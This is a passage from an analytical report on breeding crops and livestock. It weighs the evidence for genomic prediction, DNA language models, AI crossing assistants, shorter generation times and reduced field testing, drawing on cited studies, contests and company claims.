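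### A contest to predict maize yields

Contests avoid some of these problems because the entrants can't see the answers. Genomes to Fields, a public American project, grows maize hybrids in trials across the country. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes its first contest, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023. Teams received yields from 2014 to 2021, along with DNA, soil and weather data, and had to predict the yields of 548 hybrids in 26 trials in 2022. Only 8% of those hybrids had appeared in earlier trials. Of the 128 teams that registered, 30 submitted predictions.

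The organisers ranked teams by root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a prediction error. The table also shows the average correlation between predicted and actual yields within each trial, which measures how well a team ranked the hybrids.

| Place | Approach | Error (t/ha) | Correlation within trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relationship-based models, with machine learning for location averages | 2.329 | 0.357 |
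| 2 | Machine learning on weather, soil and management, without marker data | 2.345 | None |
| 4 | Linear statistics | 2.387 | 0.338 |
| 7 | Crop model combined with deep learning | 2.425 | 0.146 |
| 10 | Mixture of machine learning, linear statistics and deep learning | 2.544 | 0.220 |

The top ten teams finished within 0.215 tonnes per hectare of one another, about 2% of the average yield. A third of the teams that described their methods used deep learning, and the best of these came seventh. The winners, who worked for the seed company Corteva, made their last improvement by averaging their first entry with a much simpler relationship-based model, which raised the correlation within trials from about 0.27 to 0.36.

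The contest is weaker evidence about breeding than its size suggests. The runner-up's predictions could not rank hybrids within a trial, so they would be useless for choosing parents. They scored well because yields differed far more between places than between hybrids. Washburn and colleagues recommend judging future contests by correlation. The second contest used correlation, and its entrants could train on about 180,000 plots (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026, *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition*).

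Combining models seems to help more reliably than choosing the most advanced one. Averaging the top two entries in the first contest would have given an error of 2.288, lower than the winner's. Tomura, Powell and colleagues (2026) also found that combining models improved predictions of maize flowering time.

### Why the gains are usually small

Breeders have few records relative to the effects they want to estimate. One of the wheat datasets that Montesinos-López and colleagues used has 78,606 markers and 1,403 lines, or 56 markers per line. Interactions make the problem much worse, because 50,000 markers form about 1.25 billion pairs. *Breaking down data silos across companies to train genome‐wide predictions* (2025) notes that the populations breeders can afford are too small to show the influence of every gene and interaction. Kusmec and colleagues had to cut 98,206 markers down to 1,725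 inputs before their networks could use them.

Trait records are noisy, which limits every model's score. The correlation between predictions and records cannot exceed the square root of the records' heritability. If heritability is 0.3, even perfect predictions would correlate with the records at only 0.55. Flexible models are also more likely to fit the noise.

The linear model also captures much of the effect of interactions between genes. Suppose two genes together raise yield by one tonne per hectare, but only in lines that carry the good version of both. If each good version occurs in half the lines, a model that gives each gene a separate effect explains two-thirds of the variation. If each occurs in 80% of the lines, the model explains 89%.

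Parents also don't reliably pass on gene combinations. If a breeder crosses a line that has both good versions with one that has neither, the parents average half a tonne above a line without the bonus. Their offspring average only a quarter of a tonne above it, because only a quarter of the uniform lines bred from the cross inherit both versions. If each gene had added half a tonne by itself, the offspring would have averaged the same as their parents.

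Kusmec and colleagues distinguish between predicting a plant's own performance and predicting its breeding value, because generally only additive effects give lasting gain. A model that includes interactions may predict yields better but still lead breeders to choose worse parents.

### Hybrids and new environments

Interactions matter more when farmers plant the predicted combination itself. Most maize seed is a hybrid between two uniform lines, so a breeder choosing a hybrid to sell cares about its own yield rather than what it would pass on to offspring. A thousand lines can form 499,500 hybrids, far more than anyone can test. Kusmec and colleagues found that their predictions improved significantly when they allowed for dominance, meaning that a plant with two different versions of a gene is not halfway between plants with two copies of either version. But they did this by adding a second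 term to the conventional statistical model, without a neural network.

Models that use weather and soil data could help breeders choose varieties for places where they have run no trials. In the test by Kusmec and colleagues, nonlinear kernels predicted the yields of hybrids in new seasons best, though a linear kernel was better at predicting each site's average. These results overstate what a breeder could achieve before planting, because the models used weather measured during the season they were predicting. The contest teams had the same advantage. A breeder could instead run a model on weather from many past seasons to find hybrids that do well in most of them.

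### Finding mutations worth editing

Genomic prediction can rely on a marker near the mutation that causes an effect, but gene editing requires the mutation's exact position. *In silico prediction of variant effects* (Sendrowski, Bataillon and Ramstein, 2025) reports that statistical searches usually narrow the cause to a stretch of between 1,000 and more than 100,000 DNA letters. These searches also work poorly for rare mutations and can't assess a mutation that no plant in the study carries. A language model can score any mutation, including one that nobody has made yet.

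The models have improved quickly on tests of DNA function, but these tests don't measure yield. PlantCAD2, with 676 million parameters, beat Evo 2, a general DNA model with 7 billion, in 10 of 12 tests. Using longer stretches of DNA raised PlantCAD2's score for finding the accessible, often active, parts of the maize genome from 0.587 to 0.711, where 1 is perfect.

In *Evolutionary-scale protein language models uncover beneficial variants* (2026), Johansen, Sendowski and colleagues used a protein language model to score mutations in 387 sorghum varieties, then checked whether varieties with more high- or low-scoring mutations differed in field traits. They found significant links for several traits but not all.

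One reason may be that evolution and farmers favour different traits. A model trained on both wild and cultivated species usually scores a mutation that breaks a gene as harmful, but the high-yielding rice of the Green Revolution is short because it carries a defective copy of a growth-hormone gene. Johansen and colleagues note that comparing distant species can reveal mutations that restore a gene's normal function, but not those that suit a particular environment.

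Mutations outside genes, which often control how active a gene is, are harder to score. Sendrowski and colleagues report that the leading models can predict which genes are more active than others, but poorly predict how one gene's activity differs between individuals, and sometimes get even the direction of the difference wrong. Breeders need to predict these differences. *The DNA dialect* (2026) reports that DNA language models generally do worse on mutations outside genes than models trained on laboratory measurements of gene activity.

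In *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) used PlantCAD2 for a more modest task, ranking candidate mutations in melons. A good ranking could spare breeders many failed edits, though they would still have to grow the edited plants. Sendrowski and colleagues judge that the models are not yet mature enough to guide precision breeding on their own.

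*A Linear-Transformer Hybrid for SNP-Based Genotype-to-Phenotype Prediction in Grapevine* (2026) points out that many of these models train on full DNA sequences, while most breeding programmes read only cheap markers. This makes the models hard to use for ordinary genomic prediction. *Research on crop phenotype prediction using SNP context and whole-genome feature embedding* (2025) tries to solve this by giving a language model the DNA around each marker. But unless breeders sequence every candidate, this surrounding DNA comes from a reference genome and is the same for every plant. It can help to show which markers matter, but not how the candidates differ in the DNA between markers.

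### An assistant that suggests crosses

Breeders also use general language models as assistants. BeanGPT, built at the University of Guelph in Canada, draws on more than 314,000 scientific articles and over 40 years of the university's bean-breeding records. A grower enters local conditions, goals and disease problems, and the system suggests which beans to cross and explains why. According to the University of Guelph's *Meet the First Beans Designed with Help From AI* (2026), BeanGPT can narrow tens of thousands of possible crosses to a few hundred. The first bean bred this way took five generations, and the breeders hope to sell it within a few years.

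The programme's breeders have always had to rule out nearly all possible crosses, so the cut is less dramatic than it sounds. Two hundred possible parents can form 19,900 crosses, and the programme already makes only hundreds a year. BeanGPT may choose better, especially if it finds useful results in old notes that nobody has time to read. The university says the new bean has high yield and resists disease, but reports no comparison with crosses that breeders chose by themselves. The head of the programme, Mohsen Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi, describes the crossing as conventional. The bean still has to go through the usual generations and trials, so any time saved comes from abandoning fewer crosses later.

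### What more accuracy is worth

In the breeder's equation, gain is proportional to accuracy, so raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 increases yearly gain by 17% if nothing else changes. The table shows how much other improvements in accuracy would increase yearly gain, and how many records the linear model would need to achieve them, based on the accuracy formula given earlier.

| Accuracy, starting from 0.60 | Extra gain per year | Records needed |
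|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2% | 1.05 times as many |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.7 times as many |
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.90 | 50% | 7.6 times as many |
| 1.00 | 67% | No number is enough |

The advantage of about 2% that Montesinos-López and colleagues found corresponds to the first row, and breeders could match it by measuring about 5% more plants. A rise in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 would help much more, but a programme with a four-year cycle could gain as much by finishing each cycle seven months sooner.

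A model could also be valuable if its accuracy lasted longer, even if its first predictions were no better. In the earlier example of a crop programme, accuracy started at 0.50 and fell with each genomic cycle. Keeping it at 0.50 would raise the gain by 43%.

### The case for a larger improvement

The best argument for expecting more from AI is that the new models bring in new information. Alagarasan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Genomic language model-based genomic prediction in plant breeding* that accuracy often stops rising even when breeders add markers and refine their methods. They expect future progress to come more from better representations of the DNA than from better algorithms. A language model learns from DNA shaped by millions of years of evolution, without needing field plots. This could help most with rare mutations, because too few plants carry them for a trial to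 reveal their effects.

If such models learned to identify the mutations that cause a trait, their predictions would also stay accurate for longer, because recombination can't separate a mutation from its own effect. Selection would still reduce their accuracy, but probably more slowly.

AI models may learn to predict gene activity more easily from plants than from people. Sendrowski and colleagues report that training a model on differences between individual humans significantly improved its predictions of gene activity, though not for genes left out of the training. Breeders can grow many identical copies of a line under controlled conditions, which gives cleaner data than human tissue samples. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) suggests that improved models could predict gene activity for any plant at a fraction of the cost of measuring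 it, and that breeders could use these predictions in models of field traits.

Far larger datasets would also help, because deep learning has succeeded most where data are plentiful. Kusmec and colleagues doubt that a single public breeding programme could collect enough, but cheaper measurement might change that. Koo, in *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* (2026), describes how CGIAR plans to measure plants in thousands of plots with cameras on phones, drones and robots. Some of the technologies it tried earlier were too expensive. Researchers have also tested few of the possible network designs. *Fast‐forwarding plant breeding with deep learning‐based genomic prediction* (2025) reports that simple networks have not substantially improved on linear models, but that newer designs are giving increasingly good results.

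But more data also improve the linear model. In American Holsteins, which have by far the largest dataset described here, linear predictions of milk yield are already so accurate that better ones would add little to the gain. A better model could help more with fertility, health and crops, where accuracy is lower. Even there, perfect predictions would raise the yearly gain of a programme with an accuracy of 0.6 by only two-thirds, unless they also allowed breeders to shorten the cycle.

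## How far can generation time be shortened?

Breeders can cut a generation of spring wheat from a year in the field to about two months under artificial light. Cattle breeders already work close to the shortest generation that ordinary mating allows. Tree breeders can now predict a seedling's worth fairly well for some traits, but they still have to wait years for it to flower.

### The biological minimum

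| Organism | What the breeder waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spring wheat | Seed to seed | About 4 months, but one crop a year in most fields |
| Maize | Seed to seed | About 4 months |
| Cattle | Puberty at about a year, then 9 months of pregnancy | 21 months, or 18 with the youngest bulls |
| Macadamia | First flowers | About 4 years |
| Maritime pine | First flowers | 7–8 years |

The macadamia figure comes from *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield* and the pine figure from *Performance of genomic prediction within and across generations in maritime pine*. Both figures leave out the time needed to pollinate the flowers and ripen the seed.

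In wheat and maize, much of the delay comes from waiting for the growing season. Fields in cold countries are empty or dormant for half the year, so breeders who move plants to a greenhouse, or send seed to a warm country for the winter, can grow two or three generations a year without changing the plant's biology.

### Cattle: younger mothers, or no mothers

Embryo transfer is routine in elite dairy herds. Breeders collect eggs or embryos from a valuable heifer and have ordinary cows carry the calves. The heifer then has many calves a year instead of one, which raises selection intensity, but every calf still spends nine months in the womb.

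Breeders can shorten the generation by collecting eggs from heifers too young to carry a calf. The ovaries of a calf a few months old contain eggs that respond to hormones. If a breeder collects these eggs when the calf is three months old, fertilises them in a laboratory and implants the embryos in other cows, her first offspring are born when she is 12 months old. But eggs from such young animals develop into healthy embryos much less often than eggs from grown heifers, so breeding companies usually wait until a heifer is close to puberty.

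Bulls can't father calves this early. If fathers were 18 months old and mothers 12 months old when their sons were born, the parents' average age would be 15 months, compared with about 26 months for the parents of American Holstein bulls in 2017. An elite herd that selected equally well would then improve about 70% faster. In practice it would have fewer embryos to choose from, so the increase would be smaller.

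A more radical proposal is to breed without raising animals. A laboratory would take stem cells from an embryo, read their DNA, turn the best into eggs and sperm, fertilise them, and start again with the new embryos. Researchers have bred live mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but no laboratory has reported a calf born this way.

If the method worked in cattle and a round took four months (an assumption), the breeder's equation would give a gain of 4.5 genetic standard deviations a year, using the selection intensity of 2 and accuracy of 0.75 from the earlier table. That is 17 times the rate for the progeny-tested bull. But accuracy would fall with each round. If it fell by 23% a round, as it did between the first two generations of hens that Wolc and colleagues predicted, it would be 0.07 by the tenth round, and the gain over all ten rounds would average 1.8 standard deviations a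 year. That is still seven times the progeny-test rate, before allowing for lost genetic variation.

Those ten rounds take 40 months. Retraining the model on milk records would take 39 months, the same wait as in a progeny test. So even this method, the only one here that might approach a tenfold speed-up, would still face that delay. The breeder would also be ten generations along before learning whether the animals were fertile and healthy.

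### Crops: faster seed and instant uniformity

Speed breeding means growing plants in warm rooms under strong light for up to about 22 hours a day. Wheat, barley and chickpeas flower sooner when days are long, and *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* gives a maximum of six generations of spring wheat a year. Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it flowers, so it gains less. Rice, maize and soybeans flower in response to short days, so they need a different treatment. The rooms are expensive to run, though researchers have published designs for cheaper versions.

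Doubled haploids, which maize companies use routinely, reduce a different delay, the time needed for inbreeding. Each generation of self-pollination halves the share of the genome at which a plant carries two different versions, so six generations leave 1/64 of the original share. A doubled haploid has none after a single step. Besides producing many poor lines, the method lets the parents' chromosomes exchange pieces in only one generation, so the breeder gets fewer new combinations of closely linked genes.

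Early-flowering genes matter most in fruit trees. Researchers have inserted a birch gene into apple that makes seedlings flower within months instead of years. They can cross these plants repeatedly to bring in a trait such as disease resistance, then keep only the descendants without the birch gene. This is still a research method, and it suits the transfer of one or two known genes better than the improvement of yield, because a small flowering plant shows little about how much fruit a full-grown tree will bear.

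### Why fast generations need prediction

Breeders can tell almost nothing about a wheat plant's yield in a field when it is crowded into a small pot under lamps, and a week-old cattle embryo has no milk record, so they can choose among such plants or embryos only by their DNA. Without genomic prediction, faster generations give wheat breeders uniform lines sooner, but they still have to test those lines in trials before they know which to cross.

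*Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response*, a simulation study of breeding programmes for pulses (peas, beans and similar crops), shows how the two methods combine. Its conventional programme takes four years to make lines uniform in the field, and using a glasshouse cuts this to a year and a half.

| When the breeder chooses parents | Lines made uniform in the field | Lines made uniform in a glasshouse |
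|---|---|---|
| After the second stage of yield trials | 8.5 years | 6 years |
| As soon as the lines are uniform | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| In the second generation after the cross | 1 year | 1 year |
| In the first generation after the cross | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

The glasshouse alone shortens the interval by a factor of 1.4, and selecting earlier by DNA shortens it by 1.7. Together they shorten it by 3.4, more than the product of the two factors, 2.4. This is because each method removes a fixed number of years, which is a larger share of the interval once the other method has shortened it.

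The schemes in the last two rows don't need uniform lines, so the glasshouse makes no difference to them. At a one-year interval, a prediction needs only about 12% of the accuracy of the yield trials to match their gain per year, if selection is equally intense. But such a programme would use up genetic variation quickly and would have to retrain its model often. Also, if both parents are uniform, the first-generation plants from a cross are identical to one another, so a breeder can only choose between crosses at that stage.

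### A simulated wheat programme, and some real ones

*Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding* simulated the use of both methods to breed for resistance to Fusarium head blight, which leaves a toxin in the grain. The simulated programme made 150 crosses a year and carried 15,000 plants forward. After 20 years of ordinary field selection, it ran for another 20 under each of four schemes. One kept field selection. Two used genomic selection, once or twice per cycle, and saved one or two years by growing winter generations in a greenhouse. The fourth used genomic selection twice per cycle and speed breeding at four generations a year, which cut the cycle from 12 years to 7, or to 8 by another count in the paper.

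The combined scheme reduced the toxin 2.06 to 2.18 times as much as field selection when the breeder also used information from related traits, and 1.67 to 1.74 times as much when selecting on the toxin alone. However, the combined scheme also left less genetic variance than field selection, ending with 68–75% as much when it used the related traits and only 27% as much when it selected on the toxin alone.

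Dividing the published ratios shows that genomic selection without speed breeding gained 19–33% more than field selection when it used the related traits, and between 6% less and 6% more when it did not. Most of the advantage therefore appeared only when speed breeding was added. But the simulation had no scheme that combined speed breeding with field selection, in which lines could have become uniform just as fast without a DNA test and the breeder could then have chosen among them in trials. Without that scheme, we cannot tell how much each method's benefit depended on the other. The simulation also left out genotype-by-environment interaction, which would have made the predictions less accurate.

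The evidence for combining short generations with genomic prediction comes mainly from the experiments described earlier, in which fast genomic cycles did well in drought-stressed maize and for some traits in hens, but only matched field selection for rust resistance in wheat. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2023) are combining speed breeding with AI-based selection in wheat and barley. They expect to have much better plants "in just a year or two", which would then need to be evaluated, but the announcement gives no results.

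### Trees: the wait that prediction leaves

Trees should benefit from genomic prediction more than any other crop, because breeders normally have to wait years to measure wood or fruit, while a seedling's DNA is available within weeks. Researchers have therefore forecast large gains.

| Species | Conventional cycle | Expected cycle with prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loblolly pine | 12 years | 8 years | Plan starting in 2026 |
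| Scots pine, parents judged by their offspring | 36 years | 18 or 11 years | Forecast |
| Eucalyptus | 12 years | 6 years, or 3 with forced flowering | Forecast from 2011 |
| Apple | 7 years | 4 years | Forecast |
| Oil palm | 19 years | 6 years | Simulation |

The most detailed plan for shortening generation time is for loblolly pine, the main timber tree of the southern United States. *Genomic selection validated across two generations of loblolly pine breeding* (Isik, Shalizi and Walker, 2026) describes a model trained on one generation and used to predict the next. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with conventional estimates of breeding value for stem volume and 0.67 for straightness. Adding thousands of related trees to the training data raised both correlations to 0.70. In a less closely related population, they were only 0.34 and 0.38.

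These figures probably make the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because the conventional estimates also used the first generation's records and so share some information with the predictions.

Isik and colleagues estimate that genomic prediction could increase gain per year in tree breeding by up to 50%. They found a 6.8% gain in volume per generation with both conventional selection and prediction, then divided it by 12 years for the conventional cycle and 8 years for the cycle with prediction. Nobody has yet completed an 8-year cycle, so this is a projection. Under the conventional scheme, breeders cut shoots from the selected trees at age six and graft them into the crowns of mature trees, which makes the shoots flower sooner. Grafting, flowering, crossing and raising the next generation take the other six years. With prediction, breeders would take the shoots from seedlings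 at one or two years old. Isik and colleagues are still testing whether grafts this young will flower on time.

Even a breeder who could choose each loblolly pine as a seed would only halve the 12-year cycle, because the six years after grafting would remain. In 2011, *Capturing and genotyping the genome-wide genetic diversity of trees* forecast that combining prediction with better methods of propagation and breeding would shorten the cycle to under five years. Isik and colleagues' programme at North Carolina State University, which now has a large reference population, plans for a cycle of eight years.

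In maritime pine, breeders can first judge height and stem form at 10 to 12 years, and the trees flower at 7 or 8. A perfect prediction at the seedling stage would therefore save two to five years of a cycle that lasts more than twenty, unless breeders could also make the trees flower earlier. *Breeding for climate adaptation* forecasts that a small saving in Scots pine would add little gain for some traits. If breeders choose among the tested trees themselves, prediction might cut the cycle from 21 years to 18, which would raise the gain for those traits by as little as 1.6%. Cutting the cycle to 11 years would raise the gain by at least 66%.

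### Predictions checked against grown trees

Two teams predicted how well eucalyptus seedlings would perform, then planted them and waited to check the predictions. Such tests are rare in trees because they take so long.

In *Realized genomic selection across generations in a reciprocal recurrent selection breeding program* (2023), Simiqueli, Resende and colleagues studied 197 hybrid seedlings in Brazil and measured them six years later, at harvest age. When the training data included the seedlings' parents, predicted volume correlated at 0.80 or more with the estimates from the grown trees.

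Duarte, Jurcic and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic selection in forest trees comes to life*, got a much worse result for volume in Uruguay. They trained on three generations of trees, predicted the traits of more than 1,000 fourth-generation seedlings and measured the trees at age three. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.14 for volume, 0.33 for wood density and 0.55 for pulp yield. Training only on 67 direct ancestors raised the correlation to 0.43 for density and 0.72 for pulp yield but lowered it to 0.11 for volume. Selecting the top 5% of trees for volume by DNA would have captured 2.5% of the trees that were actually in the top 5%, compared with about 5% for random selection. For pulp yield, selecting by DNA would have captured 35%.

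The difference between the two results for volume is hard to explain fully. The match between sites is probably part of the reason, because Duarte and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.39 in another test, when the training trees were close relatives growing in similar conditions. Neither team measured the offspring of trees chosen this way, so both results measure only accuracy, and we still lack a figure for realised gain per year in a tree species.

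The time saved in eucalyptus also depends on what the breeder wants to produce. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of genomic prediction of growth and wood traits*, getting from a cross to a clone ready for planting takes 12 to 18 years, including one round of progeny trials and two of clonal trials. Simiqueli and colleagues propose using genomic prediction to skip the progeny trial, then grafting the selected trees so that they flower early. The clones would still go into field trials.

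### Oil palm: better seeds, the same wait

In oil palm, breeders spend most of a conventional breeding cycle waiting for data rather than for the plant. The cycle takes 19 years because they test each candidate's hybrid offspring, while a cycle based on DNA alone takes six (Tchounke, Sanchez and colleagues 2023, *Mate selection*). The programme simulated in that paper still tested offspring in every second generation to retrain the model, so two generations would take 25 years instead of 38, which is about 1.5 times as fast. No programme could sustain the threefold speed-up of the six-year cycle for long.

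Working breeders have been more cautious. *Genomic preselection with genotyping-by-sequencing increases performance of commercial oil palm hybrid crosses* recommends using DNA to choose which palms enter the offspring tests. This could have raised the bunch yield of the selected hybrids by more than 10%, but the tests would still be needed and would take just as many years.

The Malaysian company Sime Darby Plantation has taken genomic prediction furthest into commercial use. It screens oil palm seeds by DNA and plants the best, under the name GenomeSelect. *Translating Genetic Discoveries into Elite Oil Palm Planting Materials* (Teh 2022), a presentation by one of the company's scientists, describes testing six million seeds to plant two million. Keeping one seed in three improves the palms planted without waiting for a new breeding cycle, which the presentation says takes ten years.

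The company's estimates of the benefit have ranged from 15% to 20%. At the first commercial planting it forecast 6.1 tonnes of oil per hectare against 5.3 for its previous best material, an increase of 15%, according to a news item from the Malaysian Palm Oil Board. In 2020, after the first harvest, it cited a potential increase of 20% (Malay Mail's *Sime Darby Plantation* (2020)). Teh gives 15–16% and says field validation was still going on. These are company figures, and the palms had been in the field for only a few years.

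Sime Darby used DNA to choose the mother palms it planted in January 2017, but it still did not expect commercial production from them until 2023, about six years later.

### "Four times faster" with AI

*AI Puts Breeding Cycles at "4x Speed"* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report from August 2026, describes an AI assistant that is said to cut the development of a mung bean variety from eight years to two. The Jiangsu Academy of Agricultural Sciences and a team from Zhejiang University built it using DNA and trait records of more than 1,500 mung bean samples, which they collected over six years at five or more sites. If a breeder types in earlier ripening as a goal, for example, the assistant recommends which varieties to cross to achieve it with as little loss of yield as possible.

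The report says how long it takes to develop a variety, but gives no dates for one that went from cross to finished line in two years. It also doesn't compare the assistant's crosses with crosses breeders chose. One of the scientists credits the time saved to AI and molecular biotechnology together, without saying how much each contributed.

Most of the six years saved probably did not come from the AI assistant's recommendation of parents. Breeders choose parents before the first cross, and the offspring still have to be self-pollinated until they are uniform. Eight years allows for about one self-pollinated generation a year, plus some testing. Mung beans ripen in two to three months, so breeders could grow three or four generations a year in greenhouses or warm regions and finish in about two years, with or without AI. The assistant could also save time by sparing breeders whole rounds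 of failed crosses, and the team says that choosing by experience used to involve many detours. That saving would vary from one variety to the next, and the report doesn't measure it. The two years also seem to leave out official variety trials.

The team says the assistant helped breed a variety resistant to a viral disease in Myanmar, where farmers now grow it.

### Could AI find new ways to shorten a generation?

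Existing uses of AI in breeding mostly save time without shortening generations. Food Online's *From Rice Fields To Accelerating Vegetable Breeding* describes a camera system at North Carolina State University that assesses cucumbers in seconds, and simulations that let breeders compare strategies before planting. The Queensland researchers use AI to find the best sequence of crosses for combining good stretches of chromosome from different lines. This could reduce the number of generations a breeder needs, which is as good as shortening each one.

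None of the programmes described here has reported an AI-discovered technique that made an organism reproduce sooner. The existing techniques came from plant and animal physiology, and breeders used several of them before they had genomic prediction.

Even so, shortening generation time looks like a better target for AI than making predictions from marker data more accurate. The problems are specific, such as finding which genes to switch on so that a tree flowers early, which hormones make a calf's eggs develop normally, and which conditions turn cattle stem cells into eggs. Some of the experiments are also short, because a treatment that makes a plant flower within months shows its effect in that time. Side effects on fertility or growth would take longer to appear, and a treatment that works in apple may fail in pine.

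The possible benefit is large in trees. If breeders could halve the six years they spend after grafting loblolly pine, a cycle that started with two-year-old seedlings would take five years. Yearly gain would be 2.4 times the conventional rate, compared with 1.5 times under the present plan, provided the predictions remained equally accurate.

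## How much of field testing can prediction replace?

Prediction can replace much of the first year of yield trials, and it lets breeders grow each new line at fewer sites. It can replace little of the later testing, because a variety's ranking changes with place and season and because the models learn from trial records. Three breeding organisations each say they have saved, or hope to save, about one year. A British wheat variety takes about ten years to reach farmers.

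### From first cross to farm

An article in the British farming magazine CPM (2019), sponsored by the seed company RAGT, describes how RAGT breeds winter wheat. The breeders make close to 1,000 crosses and grow two or three generations a year. They still need more than six years to produce lines uniform enough for official tests, and by then they have narrowed millions of potential lines to about ten.

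| Stage | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, self-pollination and choosing among lines | More than 6 years | Makes lines uniform and gathers knowledge |
| Official tests | 2 years | Satisfies the law |
| Recommended List trials | 1 year | Gathers knowledge for farmers |
| Multiplying seed | Several harvests, mostly alongside the tests | Produces enough seed to sell |

The first three stages add up to more than nine years. *Synthetic Hexaploid Wheat*, from the British crop research institute NIAB, gives 7 to 10 years from the first cross to farmers' fields. Nobody can legally sell a new wheat in the UK until it joins the national Variety List, according to WGIN (2026), a British wheat research network. The Recommended List is optional. AHDB, the farmer-funded body that publishes it, runs further trials because the Variety List contains too many varieties for farmers to compare easily.

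American law does not require new wheat varieties to pass official yield trials, but American breeders test them for just as long as breeders in countries that require the trials. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed* gives a minimum of 12 years to develop a variety. Breeders spend the first five years making crosses and growing the offspring, partly at the site with the harshest winters, where they also infect the plants with stem rust. In year six they grow up to 1,800 lines in single plots. In year seven they plant 285 lines at seven locations, and then they run trials at eight locations every year until release. They begin multiplying seed in year 11, before they know which line they will release.

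A Nebraska variety is tested for more than 100 location-years, where a location-year is one location for one year. The programme's own trials from year seven supply about 47 of these, so the rest must come mainly from regional and state trials. No law requires this testing, so the breeders must think they need the information.

### How rankings change between sites and seasons

AHDB's *Winter wheat varieties grown in RL trials in 2025* gives yields for 12 varieties as a percentage of the control varieties' average. The table shows six of these varieties.

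| Variety | East | West | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hector | 106 | 109 | 107 |
| Champion | 105 | 107 | 105 |
| KWS Maximise | 105 | 107 | 97 |
| SY Nairn | 102 | 105 | 106 |
| Hadrian | 99 | 101 | 104 |
| Skyfall | 96 | 96 | 96 |

KWS Maximise yielded 3 points more than SY Nairn in the east and 9 points less in the north. It ranked joint second of 12 varieties in the east and eleventh in the north. Eight points equal about 0.9 tonnes per hectare, so a northern farmer who relied on eastern trials could lose a lot of yield. However, the northern figures for the newer varieties are tentative. Hector came first in every region, and for the best and worst varieties, results in one region were a good guide to results in the others.

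Rankings agree much less in places where water is short. *Genomic Prediction Enhanced Sparse Testing for Multi-environment Trials* (Jarquin, Howard and colleagues, 2020) studied two sets of maize hybrids at three Kenyan sites, one of them under drought. The correlation between yields at any two sites was 0.07 to 0.12 in the larger set and 0.13 to 0.37 in the smaller. With a correlation of 0.12, a hybrid in the top tenth at one site has about a 14% chance of being in the top tenth at another, compared with 10% for a hybrid picked at random. Chance differences between plots also lower these correlations, so the hybrids' true merit changed less between sites than the correlations suggest.

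Atanda, Govindan and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse testing using genomic prediction improves selection for breeding targets*, removed most of that noise statistically. They studied wheat at a single research station in Mexico, where CIMMYT's breeders create six environments by varying the sowing date, irrigation and planting method. The genetic correlations between these environments ranged from −0.04 to 0.67. When the breeders repeated the fully irrigated trial a year later, the results of the two trials had a correlation of 0.80. But the first year's fully irrigated results were almost no help in predicting which lines would do best under drought the next year (the correlation was −0.05).

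Genotype-by-environment interaction can change the size of one variety's lead over another or reverse their ranking. Breeders would choose the same variety everywhere in the first case, but in the second the choice depends on where the farmer lives. Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst (2024), in *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models*, simulated low, moderate and high levels of interaction, in which 51%, 32% and 8% of the genetic variance, respectively, was the same in every environment.

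These shares limit how much breeders can learn from a few trials. Call the share v, and suppose the breeders measure every line perfectly in n environments. The accuracy of the lines' averages as a guide to performance across all environments is then:

accuracy = √(v ÷ (v + (1 − v) ÷ n))

| Level of interaction | 1 environment | 5 environments | 20 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (v = 0.51) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
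| Moderate (v = 0.32) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| High (v = 0.08) | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

A prediction model that gives each line one score has the same limit. If its training records come from five environments, its scores reflect which genes did well in those five, and adding more lines at the same sites cannot correct this. Sites in the same season also share much of their weather, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty independent environments.

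Most simulation software oversimplifies these interactions, but when Bančič and colleagues made them realistic, genomic selection still beat selection on trial results by 50–70%.

### Rare weather and new diseases

A model can also estimate how a variety responds to heat or drought if its training records include hot and dry seasons. If a stress is rare, the model has little data to learn from. CPM reports that in 2017 several British wheats lost the grain quality that bakers need, while a new RAGT variety called Blossom kept it. Without trials that year, the breeders would have had no direct evidence of the difference.

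New strains of disease are even harder to predict, because the pathogen changes after breeders have collected the records. Brigadier, a British wheat from the 1990s, was grown on about a quarter of the wheat area until yellow rust evolved to attack it. A model trained on earlier trials would have kept rating it as resistant. Field trials would not have predicted the new strain either, but they would have shown the damage once the strain arrived.

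DNA tests identify some simple traits better than field trials do. Resistance to the orange wheat blossom midge depends on a very small part of the wheat genome. RAGT's head of genotyping calls it one of the hardest traits to identify in the field, but a cheap DNA marker identifies it reliably. By contrast, resistance to septoria, a leaf disease, depends on several genes with moderate effects, some of which also affect yield.

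### Testing some lines and predicting the rest

The simplest way to save plots is to test about half the new lines and predict the rest, as maize breeders do in the CIMMYT scheme mentioned earlier. Beyene, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Comparison of Tropical Maize Hybrids Selected Through Genomic and Phenotypic Selections*, checked how well this works in Kenya. Of 1,492 uniform maize lines, they tested 855 as hybrids, in two plots at each of four sites, and predicted the other 637 from their DNA. This saved about 5,100 of the 11,900 plots needed to test every line, or 43%.

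The next year the breeders compared 176 lines chosen on trial results with 172 chosen on predictions alone. The two groups performed about equally. The best 15% of hybrids from each group outyielded commercial varieties by 21–23% with ample water and by 51–52% under drought. The scheme cost 32% less than testing every line.

This is strong evidence that breeders can skip many first-year plots, but the conditions favoured prediction. Every untested line had at least 50 tested full siblings, and nearly all the families shared one parent. The scheme also saved no time, because the breeders had to harvest the tested half before they could predict the other half. They would save a season only if they predicted all the new lines from earlier years' records, a step that Beyene and colleagues propose for later.

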